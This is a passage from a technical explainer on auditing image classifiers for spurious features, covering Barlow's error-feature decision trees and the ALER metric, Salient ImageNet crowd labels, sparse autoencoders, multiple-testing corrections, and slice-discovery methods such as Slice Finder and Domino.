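Singla and colleagues tested all three views on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. They chose the 20 classes where the robust network had the highest error rates, the 20 where it had the lowest, and 20 from the middle. They grouped each class's images once by true label and once by predicted label, and took the ten features most closely linked to errors in each group, which gave 1,200 visualisations. Five workers assessed each visualisation, except for 29 that only four assessed. In total, 312 people gave 5,971 answers.

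The workers saw the photographs, the heatmaps and the feature attacks together. They described the feature in a few words and then at more length, and rated how easy this was and how confident they felt. For more than 800 of the 1,200 features, the average rating was above 3 on both questions. The workers also said which view had helped most:

| Most useful view | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 43.18% |
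| Feature attacks | 17.67% |
| Both | 32.14% |
| Neither | 7% |

Respondents clearly preferred heatmaps, but in about half of their answers they credited feature attacks at least partly. A majority chose "neither" for only 0.92% of the features, or about 11.

These ratings measure how well people thought they had understood the features, and their descriptions are less reassuring. Workers found one feature of "scuba diver" easy, but their short descriptions of it were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". Singla and colleagues measured agreement by how similar the words' meanings were, and these five answers scored 0. A feature of "pole" that workers found difficult scored 0.26. Longer descriptions generally agreed better, so the three-word limit on short ones may be part of the problem. Still, an auditor should ask more than one person to name a feature,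 and shouldn't take their confidence as a sign that the name is right.

The study also doesn't compare robust features with those of a standard network, or test whether the photographs alone would have been enough.

### Labelling 5,000 features as core or spurious

With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, ImageNet has about two million class-feature pairs, too many for people to inspect. Singla and Feizi therefore rank the features of each class by how much they contribute to its score in the robust network. The importance of feature $j$ for class $i$ is

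$$IV_{i,j}=\bar r_j(i)\,w_{ij},$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the average activation of the feature over the images that the robust network assigns to the class, and $w_{ij}$ is the feature's weight for the class, as before. People then look only at the five features with the highest importance.

Barlow instead selects features by their link to errors. Singla and Feizi object that a model may use a spurious feature to classify every image in a collection correctly. There are then no errors to link to the feature, and the fault stays hidden until the model is run on different images. Ranking features by importance avoids this problem, but it uses the robust network's weights, so a feature can rank first even if the audited model makes little use of it.

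For each pair, workers saw one panel about the class and one about the feature. The class panel showed the object's names, definition and broader category, links to Wikipedia and three photographs. The feature panel showed the five images that most activated the feature, among those the network assigned to the class, along with their heatmaps and feature attacks. Workers then labeled the feature as main object, separate object or background, gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

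Five workers judged each pair. A pair counted as core if at least three chose "main object", and as spurious if at least three chose "separate object" or "background". A pair could be labeled spurious by three votes to two, even if those three workers were split between the last two options.

Singla and Feizi labelled 232 classes, including many of those with the highest and lowest accuracy. Singla and colleagues labelled the other 768 in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. Of the 5,000 pairs, 4,370 were core and 630 spurious. (The published counts of spurious pairs for the two rounds, 160 and 468, total 628.) The spurious pairs were spread over 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five features were spurious.

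About one in eight of the robust network's most important features is not part of the object, and more than a third of the classes have at least one such feature. The other 643 classes may also have some, since nobody examined features ranked below fifth.

The workers had judged each feature from only five images, so Singla and colleagues checked whether the same attribute appeared in others. From the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training images per class, they took the 260 with the highest activations for each pair. They showed new workers 15 of these with heatmaps, in three panels from high to low activation. In 95.26% of the pairs, most workers said that the heatmaps focused on the same attribute throughout.

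The figure was 96.48% for core features but only 86.83% for spurious ones, so for 83 of the 630 spurious features, the name given to the top five images may not fit the rest. An audit depends mainly on the spurious features, so an auditor who relies on these names should check well beyond the first five images before attributing errors to a feature such as flowers.

### Cues that people don't expect or can't see

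Workers can only judge what they can see in the images. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their approach may fail for spurious signals with no location, such as gender or race, because heatmaps and feature attacks can't show them. A colour tint or slight blur over the whole image would pose a similar problem.

Comparing a feature's top and bottom images can suggest a cue that its heatmap can't identify by itself. On CelebA, Wang and colleagues found features for hair colour whose heatmaps covered the face instead of the hair. The people in the top images for each feature all seemed to be of one race, and those in the bottom images of another. Wang and colleagues concluded that a model might associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on blond people with brown skin. Their evidence was a small number of portraits and an impression of the race of the people in them.

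A broader challenge comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They built models with known faults by adding a signal to one class of the training images. The signal was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and the images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They then tested three kinds of explanation:

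- Feature attribution produces a heatmap for a single prediction.
- Concept activation measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user supplies.
- Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew what to look for, attribution and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes, but they worked less well for the blur. To simulate an unknown signal, the researchers compared the explanations of faulty and sound models on images without the signal. None of the methods could reliably distinguish the two. Attribution also indicated that some models depended on the signal when they didn't.

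Adebayo and colleagues then gave 200 people explanations of a dog-breed classifier and asked whether they would recommend it for deployment. No method was effective for the group that did not know about the possible spurious signals. In the group that did know, only concept activation helped, and only when the signals were visible. This is less encouraging than the wolf and husky experiment, in which nearly all the students mentioned snow after seeing explanations. However, snow that fills the bottom of a photograph is easy to notice, and the pictures in that experiment contained it.

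*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare different types of explanation methods when the spurious signal is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective after all.

The robust-feature approach avoids part of the objection because it searches the whole collection for the images that activate a feature most strongly, rather than explaining an image the auditor picks. If a feature responds to a hospital tag, images with the tag come up first, whether or not anyone suspected it. But this works only if the robust network has such a feature and the tag is in the collection. The approach doesn't prevent false alarms, since the audited model's predictions may not depend on a feature that people can recognise in the data.

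### Sparse autoencoders

Some neural features have no single meaning, and researchers call such units polysemantic. When Singla and colleagues asked 14 machine-learning practitioners to interpret features, four had trouble with one of the two sets they saw, in part because a feature combined two things, such as sky and wires. One explanation is that a network represents more patterns than it has units, so it encodes each pattern across several units, each of which also helps encode other patterns.

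A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the patterns. It is a small network that turns a vector of activations $a$ into a much longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs $a$ from it:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises large activations in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of $z$ becomes a candidate feature. This requires no labels or adversarial training, and the activations can come from the audited model itself.

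Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether such features match things people have names for. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations of DINOv3, a large image network, and looked for features that picked out the object classes of ADE20K, a set of photographs with labelled regions. The autoencoder had a reasonably good feature for 26.4% of the classes, compared with 7.9% for the best older method. A variant that learns broad features before finer ones reached 40.5%.

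This is a clear improvement, but most classes still had no good match. Beattie and colleagues cite evidence that the features can differ between training runs. Two audits of the same model could therefore produce different lists.

Another question is whether the features preserve the information that the original network uses. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, fitted linear classifiers to autoencoder features and to the original activations, and compared them on ImageNet and four altered versions of it. They describe the results as an improvement, but it depends on the network:

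| Network | ImageNet | Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2% → 83.8% | 58.2% → 61.8% | 75.2% → 66.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7% → 81.9% | 42.1% → 39.6% | 57.5% → 55.8% |
| ResNet | 80.1% → 78.3% | 5.0% → 2.6% | 27.3% → 23.2% |

The ResNet got worse on all five datasets. The autoencoder's features probably omit some of the information that a network of this type uses for its predictions, or at least make it harder for a linear classifier to use.

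Olson and colleagues also checked whether features correspond to broader categories, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Of 491,520 features from all layers of DINOv2, 479 (about one in a thousand) matched a category almost perfectly, compared with none of the network's own 61,440 units. This result matters less for an audit than it might seem, since water and human hands aren't categories of ImageNet labels.

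Sharma tested whether changing the features changes predictions. He trained a classifier to 92.2% accuracy on 10,000 photographs of aircraft from 70 families, then fitted an autoencoder with 8,192 features to the classifier's last stage. He picked eight features he could interpret, including ones for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, he took the 50 image patches with the highest activations. In one test he blurred that part of the photograph, and in another he left the photograph unchanged and set the feature to zero inside the network.

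| Intervention | Average drop in the correct class's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the larger size | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere in the image | 0.098 | 0% |

The features pointed to regions that mattered, but suppressing any single feature hardly made a difference. Sharma attributes this to the evidence for an aircraft type being spread over many features, so that the others make up for the loss of one. Blurring a patch and its neighbours is also a much larger intervention than suppressing a feature, because it removes everything in up to 9 of the grid's 49 cells, including patterns that belong to other features. A random region may contain only sky, in which case blurring it has less effect partly because the aircraft is left intact.

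All eight features were hand-picked parts of aircraft, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method finds spurious features. It does suggest how an auditor could use one after finding it. A feature for an airline's livery, for example, could show the auditor which part of the image to alter. Altering that part would test dependence better than switching off the feature, because the model may still rely on the livery through other features even if switching this one off has no effect.

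Testing such a long list of features also produces false positives. If an auditor tests 16,384 features for a link with errors, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 820 will appear linked by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, raises this concern about language models, and it applies equally to images. Even the 2,048 features of a robust ResNet-50 would produce about 100 false positives, so an auditor needs a stricter threshold or a second set of images to confirm the links.

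## Correlating errors with features

Once every image has a value for each feature, an auditor can look for features that correlate with errors. Barlow, which takes its features from a robust network, does this with a small decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no splits such as "buckle feature below 0.36". Singla and colleagues borrowed the idea from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to trace a failure back to the conditions behind it. They use the tree to give engineers a few short rules about where the errors are, not to predict individual errors.

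### Barlow's procedure

1. Run the audited model on a set of labelled images. Mark each image 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right.
2. Pick a class and collect its images, either by true label or by prediction. Among images labelled "goldfish", the errors are goldfish that the model missed. Among images that the model calls "goldfish", the errors are false alarms.
3. Run the same images through the robust network and record its 2,048 neural features.
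4. Rank the features by their mutual information with the error marks, and keep the top 20.
5. Fit a decision tree that separates errors from correct predictions using those 20 features. It has at most three levels of splits, and so at most eight leaves (the sets of images at the ends of its branches).
6. Report each leaf whose error rate exceeds the base error rate by more than a margin $\delta$ and that contains more than a share $\tau$ of the errors.

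Singla and colleagues keep the trees shallow because people can hold only a few pieces of information in mind at once. They analyse one class at a time because failures differ a lot between classes.

Mutual information measures how much a feature reduces the uncertainty about whether the model is wrong. If a share $p$ of the images are errors, the uncertainty in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

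Suppose that a split divides $n$ images with $e$ errors into leaves, and that leaf $l$ has $n_l$ images and $e_l$ errors. Barlow's metrics are then

- the error rate of a leaf, $\mathrm{ER}_l = e_l/n_l$;
- its error coverage, $\mathrm{EC}_l = e_l/e$;
- the base error rate of the whole group, $\mathrm{BER} = e/n$;
- the importance value of a leaf, $\mathrm{IV}_l = \mathrm{ER}_l\times\mathrm{EC}_l$, which is high when a leaf has both a high error rate and a large share of the errors;
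- the average leaf error rate of the tree, $\mathrm{ALER} = \sum_l \mathrm{ER}_l\times\mathrm{EC}_l$.

The mutual information between the split and the errors is $I = H(\mathrm{BER}) - \sum_l \frac{n_l}{n}H(\mathrm{ER}_l)$, which is zero when errors are equally common in every leaf.

### Purses without a buckle

For the class "purse", the feature that mattered most responds to buckles. Singla and colleagues published rates rather than counts, but for a class of 1,300 images the following counts reproduce all their figures:

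| | Buckle feature below 0.3641 | Buckle feature above | All purses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 615 | 685 | 1,300 |
| Errors | 257 | 144 | 401 |
| Error rate | 41.8% | 21.0% | 30.8% (BER) |
| Error coverage | 64.1% | 35.9% | 100% |
| Importance value | 0.268 | 0.075 | 0.343 (ALER) |

The standard ResNet-50 misses purses about twice as often when the buckle feature is low. Singla and colleagues show randomly chosen errors from this leaf, and none has a visible buckle. With their evaluation settings of $\delta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.2$, Barlow would report the leaf, because its error rate is 10.9 points above the base, just over the 10-point threshold.

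The uncertainty is 0.8914 bits before the split, 0.9805 bits in the low leaf, and 0.7419 bits in the high leaf. The average of the two leaves, weighted by size, is 0.8548 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.037 bits, or 4% of the original uncertainty. A feature can therefore be associated with a doubling of the error rate and still leave most of the errors unexplained.

The usual measures of a classifier would make this tree look useless. It would predict an error only in a leaf where more than half the images are errors. Neither leaf qualifies, so the tree would predict that the model gets every purse right, and it would miss all 401 errors. Singla and colleagues introduced ALER to give credit for a leaf like the low-buckle one.

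### What a high ALER does and doesn't guarantee

Every error falls in exactly one leaf, so the coverages add up to 1 and ALER is a weighted mean of the leaf error rates. (The paper says the error rates add up to 1, which is evidently a misprint.) A weighted mean can't exceed all of its terms, so at least one leaf must have an error rate at least as high as ALER. For purses, ALER is 34.3% and the low-buckle leaf has an error rate of 41.8%.

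However, the weights favour leaves with many errors, which pushes ALER up even when the split means nothing. Since $\mathrm{EC}_l = \frac{n_l}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{ER}_l}{\mathrm{BER}}$, we can rewrite the metric as

$$\mathrm{ALER} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{BER}}\sum_l \frac{n_l}{n}\,\mathrm{ER}_l^2 = \mathrm{BER} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{BER}}\sum_l \frac{n_l}{n}\,(\mathrm{ER}_l-\mathrm{BER})^2 .$$

The last sum consists of squares, so ALER can never fall below the base error rate. It equals the base only if all leaves have exactly the same error rate, which rarely happens even if someone divides the images by rolling dice. If the split is random and has $k$ leaves, the expected excess is

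$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ALER}-\mathrm{BER}] = \frac{(k-1)(1-\mathrm{BER})}{n-1}.$$

A random division of 1,300 purses into two leaves would have an average excess of 0.05 percentage points, well below the buckle's 3.5. But with 50 purses and eight leaves, the average would be about 10 points, so an auditor who compared only the scores would prefer that random split to the buckle.

This also affects Singla and colleagues' finding that deeper trees score much better on ALER minus BER. Splitting a leaf further can never lower ALER, so some of the improvement is automatic.

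### Why 50 images per class are too few

Singla and colleagues analysed ImageNet's training images because there are about 1,300 per class, compared with 50 in the validation set. A standard test for the difference between two error rates shows how much this matters. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ images in the two leaves,

$$z = \frac{\mathrm{ER}_1-\mathrm{ER}_2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{BER}\,(1-\mathrm{BER})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} = \frac{0.418-0.210}{0.0257} \approx 8.1 .$$

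A difference of 8 standard errors would almost never arise by chance. If the 50 validation images had the same proportions, about 24 purses would be in the low leaf and 26 in the high one. The difference in error rates would still be 21 points, but $z$ would be only 1.6. A difference at least that large in either direction arises by chance about 11% of the time, even for a single feature that the auditor chose in advance.

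Searching through many features makes the small sample a much bigger problem. If 2,048 features were independent of each other and unrelated to the errors, the highest mutual information among them would still be around 0.007 bits with 1,300 images, a fifth of the buckle's value. With 50 images, it would be roughly 0.18 bits, about five times the buckle's value, and the buckle could easily drop out of the top 20.

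### Greenery, stitching and dog collars

The table below gives other cases that Singla and colleagues found for the same ResNet-50. The second and fourth columns are calculated from their published figures. For instance, a leaf's share of the images is $\mathrm{BER}\times\mathrm{EC}_l/\mathrm{ER}_l$.

| Images and condition | Share of images | Error rate if it holds | Error rate otherwise | Error coverage |
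|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "monastery", little greenery | 22% | 63.5% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Labelled "maillot" (a swimsuit), much water | 42% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 48.2% |
| Labelled "tiger cat", no close-up of the face | 25% | 87.5% | 36.9% | 44.6% |
| Labelled "hog", no pinkish animal | 38% | 68.4% | 11.5% | 78.4% |
| Labelled "baseball", no visible stitching | 34% | 30.3% | 0.5% | 97.1% |
| Predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", no dog collar | 30% | 31.8% | 16.3% | 45.6% |

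Greenery, water and collars are spurious features, while the others belong to the object. Most of the eleven published examples for true labels also belong to the object, so an auditor who uses Barlow to find spurious features can expect to go through many object features that the model merely overemphasises. The swimsuit example is one of the paper's main illustrations, but its error rate is only 9.7 points above the base rate, which does not meet the paper's own threshold.

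When the model predicts Rhodesian ridgeback, a dog breed, for an image with no collar, the prediction is a false alarm 31.8% of the time. Singla and colleagues conclude that the collar is important for correct predictions, but a model that ignored collars could produce the same numbers. According to the published rates, the collar feature is high in 74% of the correct predictions and 54% of the false alarms. We would see this if ridgebacks in ImageNet wear collars more often than the animals the model confuses with them. A model that treated collars as evidence for the breed would also tend to mistake other dogs with collars for ridgebacks, which would raise the error rate for images with collars.

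Only grouping by prediction has this problem, because such a group mixes several true classes and the feature may help tell them apart. If the images are grouped by true class and all of them are purses, a buckle can't help separate purses from other objects. Buckles may still occur alongside something else that makes a purse hard to recognise, so the evidence is better but not conclusive.

### How many classes have a leaf worth reporting

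Singla and colleagues fitted trees for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each tree, they took the leaf with the highest importance value and checked whether it had an error rate more than 10 points above the base and more than 20% of the errors. The table gives the share of classes where it did:

| Audited model | Tree depth | Grouped by label | Grouped by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 59.6% | 21.1% |
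| Standard | 3 | 90.0% | 64.9% |
| Robust | 1 | 97.7% | 78.7% |
| Robust | 3 | 89.9% | 80.4% |

When the images were grouped by label, a single split on one feature was enough in most classes for the standard model. False alarms were harder to describe. For the robust model grouped by label, the share of classes where a tree was enough fell as the trees got deeper, possibly because deeper trees spread the errors over smaller leaves and the check uses only one leaf per tree.

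These shares don't measure how many classes have a spurious feature, because a leaf also counts when its feature is part of the object, such as the stitching on a baseball. There is also no comparison with random features or shuffled error marks, so part of the increase with depth may again be automatic.

### A study with 14 practitioners

Singla and colleagues also tested whether engineers could use the results. They recruited 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, where most of the paper's authors worked, and met with each for an hour. The participants imagined that their team was about to deploy a robust ResNet-50 and needed to know where it failed. Each inspected two groups of images, along with a tree of depth two for each group and pictures of the features it split on. The first group was one of five whose features crowd workers had found easy to describe, and the second was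 chosen at random.

All participants could describe the features of at least one group, and ten could describe those of both. They also noticed spurious features. One participant objected that a feature for "seat belt" looked like a hair detector. Another thought the model recognised water jugs well only in professional photographs or against a clean background. A third described an overemphasised feature, saying that the model relied on the face to recognise a dog breed and should also use the legs and the length and colour of the hair.

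When asked what they would do about the errors, participants most often proposed collecting more data, such as images of tiger cats on backgrounds that aren't green. They were generally enthusiastic in a survey they filled out in private.

The study shows that engineers can turn the trees into plausible explanations and plans, but nobody carried the plans out, so we don't know whether they would have reduced the errors. The study also had no control group using another tool, and it didn't test whether participants would reject a rule that had arisen by chance. Such a test would matter in practice because people can usually come up with an explanation for a feature once they're told it is associated with errors.

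### Pandora and Slice Finder

Barlow combines ideas from two 2018 methods. The first is Pandora, described in *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018), which explains the failures of systems with several parts. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, who all later worked on Barlow, tested Pandora on a photo-captioning program. In this program, a detector listed the objects it recognised, a language model wrote candidate captions from the list, and a third part picked the best one. Crowd workers judged whether the caption of each of 1,000 images would satisfy a visually impaired user, and they corrected the detector's lists. Pandora then grouped the images by topic and fitted decision trees that predicted unsatisfactory captions from either the content of the image or the state of the system's parts.

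Overall, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory, but the share ranged from 45.5% for one group of pictures of men to 100% for vegetables. The most useful findings were that the detector reported a cat in 20% of the images, although only 3.8% contained one, and that captions for baseball pictures were usually wrong when the detector reported a kite.

Decision trees for single topics, using content features from the crowd, predicted satisfaction with 75.6% accuracy on average. One tree for all the images reached 59.7%, hardly better than the 57.8% from always guessing "satisfactory". The topic's own tree was about as accurate as the constant guess for pictures of trains (77.5% against 77.4%), but more accurate for tennis (82.5% against 65.6%). These differences are uncertain because the 1,000 images were spread over 30 topics, or about 33 per topic.

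Slice Finder, by Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, works on tables of data such as census records. A slice is a set of records that share one or more values, such as "married" or "male and German". Slice Finder compares the model's average loss on a slice $S$ with its average loss on all other records $S'$. It runs a significance test and also computes an effect size,

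$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}},$$

where $\psi$ is the average loss and $\sigma^2$ its variance across records. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If we count each error as a loss of 1, the buckle split has an effect size of 0.46. Unlike $z$, this value would be the same with 50 images, which is why an auditor needs both numbers.

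Slice Finder can search with a decision tree or a lattice, which goes through single values first and then combinations. On the census data, the tree produced one slice that had an effect size of 1.07 but contained only five people. The lattice search found large slices, such as one of 14,065 married people, which had an effect size of 0.58. In a similar example from *FreaAI* (2021), a slice of 8,538 people with 79.7% accuracy was a more significant failure than a slice of 122 people with 68.8% accuracy. *AutoSlicer* (2022) sets both a minimum slice size and a significance threshold.

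### Thousands of features at once

Chung and colleagues point out that even eight tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of at least one false positive, since $1-0.95^8 = 0.34$. With 2,048 independent features, a false positive is practically certain. Barlow has no significance test, and its two thresholds don't always exclude chance results. In a class of 1,300 images with a base error rate of 30%, a leaf that barely meets both thresholds has 195 images and 78 errors. This is 3.3 standard errors above the base rate, and on average about one of 2,048 meaningless features would reach that level by chance. The tree also tries many cut-off values for each feature, which makes false positives more likely.

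The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. $z$ must then be at least 4.2 for 2,048 features, and about 5.6 for all two million class-feature pairs in ImageNet. The buckle exceeds both thresholds. A feature with the same effect would need about 350 images to have a 50% chance of reaching 4.2.

Bonferroni's correction misses many real effects when there are many tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

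$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and reports the first $k$ features. With $q = 5\%$ and 2,048 features, an auditor could report 100 of them if the hundredth-smallest p-value were at most 0.0024, a hundred times Bonferroni's limit.

Slice Finder uses a third method, α-investing, which starts with an allowance for false positives, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery. Its main advantage is that a user can keep exploring without knowing the number of tests in advance. In Chung and colleagues' comparison on census data, α-investing was slightly more accurate than the other two methods.

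For Barlow, the best check is probably to shuffle the error marks. The auditor randomly reassigns the marks among the images of a class, which keeps the number of errors the same but removes any link with the features. The auditor then repeats the whole procedure, including the ranking, the choice of 20 features and the tree, and records the best ALER. After 1,000 rounds, the ALER of a real result should be higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. This test accounts for the search over cut-off values and for features that resemble each other, and it gives ALER a baseline, which it otherwise lacks. It produces one p-value per class, and the auditor can apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to these p-values.

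The problem has grown with sparse autoencoders. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) searches 2,048 features of a robot-control model for those associated with success or failure, using only 500 runs. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks features by their relation to a text classifier's errors and identifies the large number of features as a difficulty.

Another safeguard is to check whether errors increase steadily with a feature. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for programs that locate objects in images. A language model proposes conditions such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits them. One version keeps a condition if the rank correlation between score and error is at least 0.5 with a p-value below 0.05. For purses, the equivalent check is whether errors become steadily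 more common as the value of the buckle feature falls, rather than only comparing error rates above and below 0.3641. This check is sensible, but testing many conditions at the 0.05 limit still requires a correction for the number of tests.

### Errors on training images

Using training images solves the problem of sample size, but *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) notes that deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so their mistakes there reveal much less about how they will do on new images. The ResNet-50 still misclassified 31% of its training images of purses, which left plenty of errors to analyse. On Waterbirds, however, Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training image correctly but misclassified 40% of the test images in its worst group, so Barlow would have no training errors to analyse.

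The remedy is to look for rules on one set of images and confirm them on another that played no part in training or in the search. The auditor should fix the feature, the cut-off and the direction before testing on the second set. The difference will usually be smaller there, because the search favours features that happened to look strong in the first set. Confirming a single rule takes far fewer images than searching for one. For an effect as large as the buckle's, about 125 images give an 80% chance of confirming it in a one-sided test at the 5% level. ImageNet's 50 validation images per class give slightly less than an even chance, so failing to confirm a rule on them would be only weak evidence against it.

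### Wrong labels

If an image has the wrong label, a correct prediction counts as an error, so bad labels can easily look like a fault in the model. To create slices with a known problem, Chung and colleagues flipped half the labels in randomly chosen slices without changing the model, and Slice Finder identified those slices as problematic. In *VISLIX* (2025), experts examined the errors of a car detector. Poor labelling probably caused the errors in one slice, which contained cars partly hidden behind buses, fences or windows.

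ImageNet's swimsuit classes may be another example. The dataset has both a "maillot" class and a "maillot, tank suit" class, with no obvious way to tell them apart. The water feature may correlate with errors because the two classes contain different kinds of photographs, not because water confuses the model.

Shuffling and held-out images don't help here, because the feature really is correlated with wrong labels, and the correlation will appear in any set that people labelled the same way. Someone has to look at the images instead. A reasonable approach is to draw random errors from both sides of the split, have people relabel them without knowing which side they came from, and recompute the error rates.

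The feature values can be wrong too. *HiBug2* (2025), which searches combinations of automatically assigned attributes for high error rates, argues that a few wrong attributes hardly change a slice's average. That is true for occasional random mistakes, but the argument is weaker if the program that assigns the attributes tends to fail on the same dark or blurred pictures as the audited model, because its mistakes will then correlate with the model's errors.

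### Features that occur together

Nushi and colleagues explain that a decision tree often uses only one of several correlated features, because the others add little information once the tree has split on the first. If greenery and blue sky usually appear together in pictures of monasteries, the tree may include only greenery even if the model depends on the sky. The researchers suggest refitting the tree without the chosen feature, or reading the full ranking of features by mutual information. That ranking can be redundant, since several of Barlow's top 20 features may be versions of one attribute.

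Some features may also reflect the object's size. A neural feature in a ResNet-50 is an average over the whole image, so a buckle that covers one cell of the 7 by 7 grid adds far less to it than a buckle that covers ten. A low value for the buckle feature could mean that the purse has no buckle or that the purse is small, and small objects are harder to recognise. The same applies to the close-up faces of tiger cats and the stitching on baseballs. An auditor can compare error rates between images with low and high feature values in which the object takes up about the same area. If the difference disappears, adding pictures of purses without buckles probably won't help much.

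### Features that the audited model may not use

Barlow's features describe the images but may not describe the audited model. *CB-SLICE* (2026) criticises explanations that rely on correlations with such outside features. It uses a concept bottleneck and distinguishes errors where the model got a concept wrong from errors where it got the concepts right but their combination was rare.

Sparse autoencoders can extract features from the audited model's own activations. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, extracted 49,152 features from CLIP and similar models and trained a small network to predict from them whether a classification was correct. On ImageNet images outside the training data, the network reached an AUROC of 81.4%. This is the probability that, given a random error and a random correct classification, it rates the error as more likely to be wrong. Guessing would score 50%.

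In a harder version of the task, the network also had to classify whether an error came from an ordinary, corrupted or deliberately manipulated image. Its accuracy was 73.0% when it used only the 300 most active features of each image and 72.1% when it used all of them, so the other features did not improve accuracy. Ma and colleagues also found that features specific to the correct class were weaker in misclassified images, while ambiguous or style-related features were stronger.

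These features come from the model under audit, but they can accompany an error without causing it. For example, when a model fails to recognise a purse, its purse-related features will be weak almost by definition. Singla and colleagues propose causal studies as the next step for Barlow, particularly when the audited model isn't the robust one. For the purse, such a study would mean covering the buckle in a picture the model classifies correctly and checking whether the prediction changes.

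## Finding groups of errors without named features

If no feature on the list describes a fault, the auditor can instead group similar-looking images that the model gets wrong, then inspect each group to see what its images have in common. Researchers call this slice discovery.

To group images by appearance, a program needs an embedding, which gives each image a list of numbers so that similar images have similar lists. Like a feature list, the embedding limits what the groups can reveal, but nobody has to name the features beforehand.

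### Domino

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use CLIP's image-text embeddings. Their method has three steps:

1. **Embed.** Compute an embedding $z_i$ for every image in a validation set.
2. **Slice.** Group the images by their embeddings, their true labels $y_i$ and the audited model's predictions $\hat y_i$.
3. **Describe.** Find the phrase that best fits each group.

The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from $k$ overlapping slices. It looks for the slices that maximise

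$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

$P(S_j)$ is the share of images in slice $j$, and $P(z_i\mid S_j)$ is a normal distribution around the slice's centre. The last two factors favour slices in which the model makes the same kind of mistake, and $\gamma$ sets how much these factors count relative to appearance.

Suppose the model calls a certain landbird a waterbird, and the image could belong to either of two equally large slices of landbirds. The model calls 10% of the first slice waterbirds and 80% of the second. Based on appearance, the image is five times as likely under the first slice, so if only appearance counts ($\gamma=0$), it has a 17% chance of belonging to the second. That chance rises to 62% with $\gamma=1$ and 93% with $\gamma=2$. A high $\gamma$ therefore produces slices with consistent errors,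 but their images may look less alike.

To describe a slice, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase $t$ whose embedding matches the difference best:

$$\arg\max_t\; z_t^{\top}\left(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}\right).$$

Without the subtraction, the best phrase for landbirds on water might be "bird". In tests on photographs, Domino ranked thousands of phrases and put the correct name or a synonym first for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on their type. The correct name was among the first ten for about half of the slices. An auditor should therefore read several phrases and treat them as suggestions.

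### Scoring on slices with a known answer

Eyuboglu and colleagues also built the benchmark that later papers call dcbench, which has 1,235 test cases. Each has a dataset, a model and at least one known slice on which the model does badly. Most of the datasets contain photographs, and others contain chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. The slices are of three types. A rare slice makes up 1% to 10% of its class, a noisy-label slice has many wrong labels, and a correlation slice arises because the label is correlated with another attribute, as in Waterbirds.

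The usual score is precision at 10. For each discovered slice, this is the share of the ten images belonging to it most strongly that come from the known slice. The highest share among the discovered slices is the final score.

Eyuboglu and colleagues report that Domino identified 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, its average precision was 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method. But on correlation slices, the type that matters most for spurious features, Domino did worse than a much simpler baseline that sorts images into the cells of a confusion matrix, one for each combination of true and predicted label.

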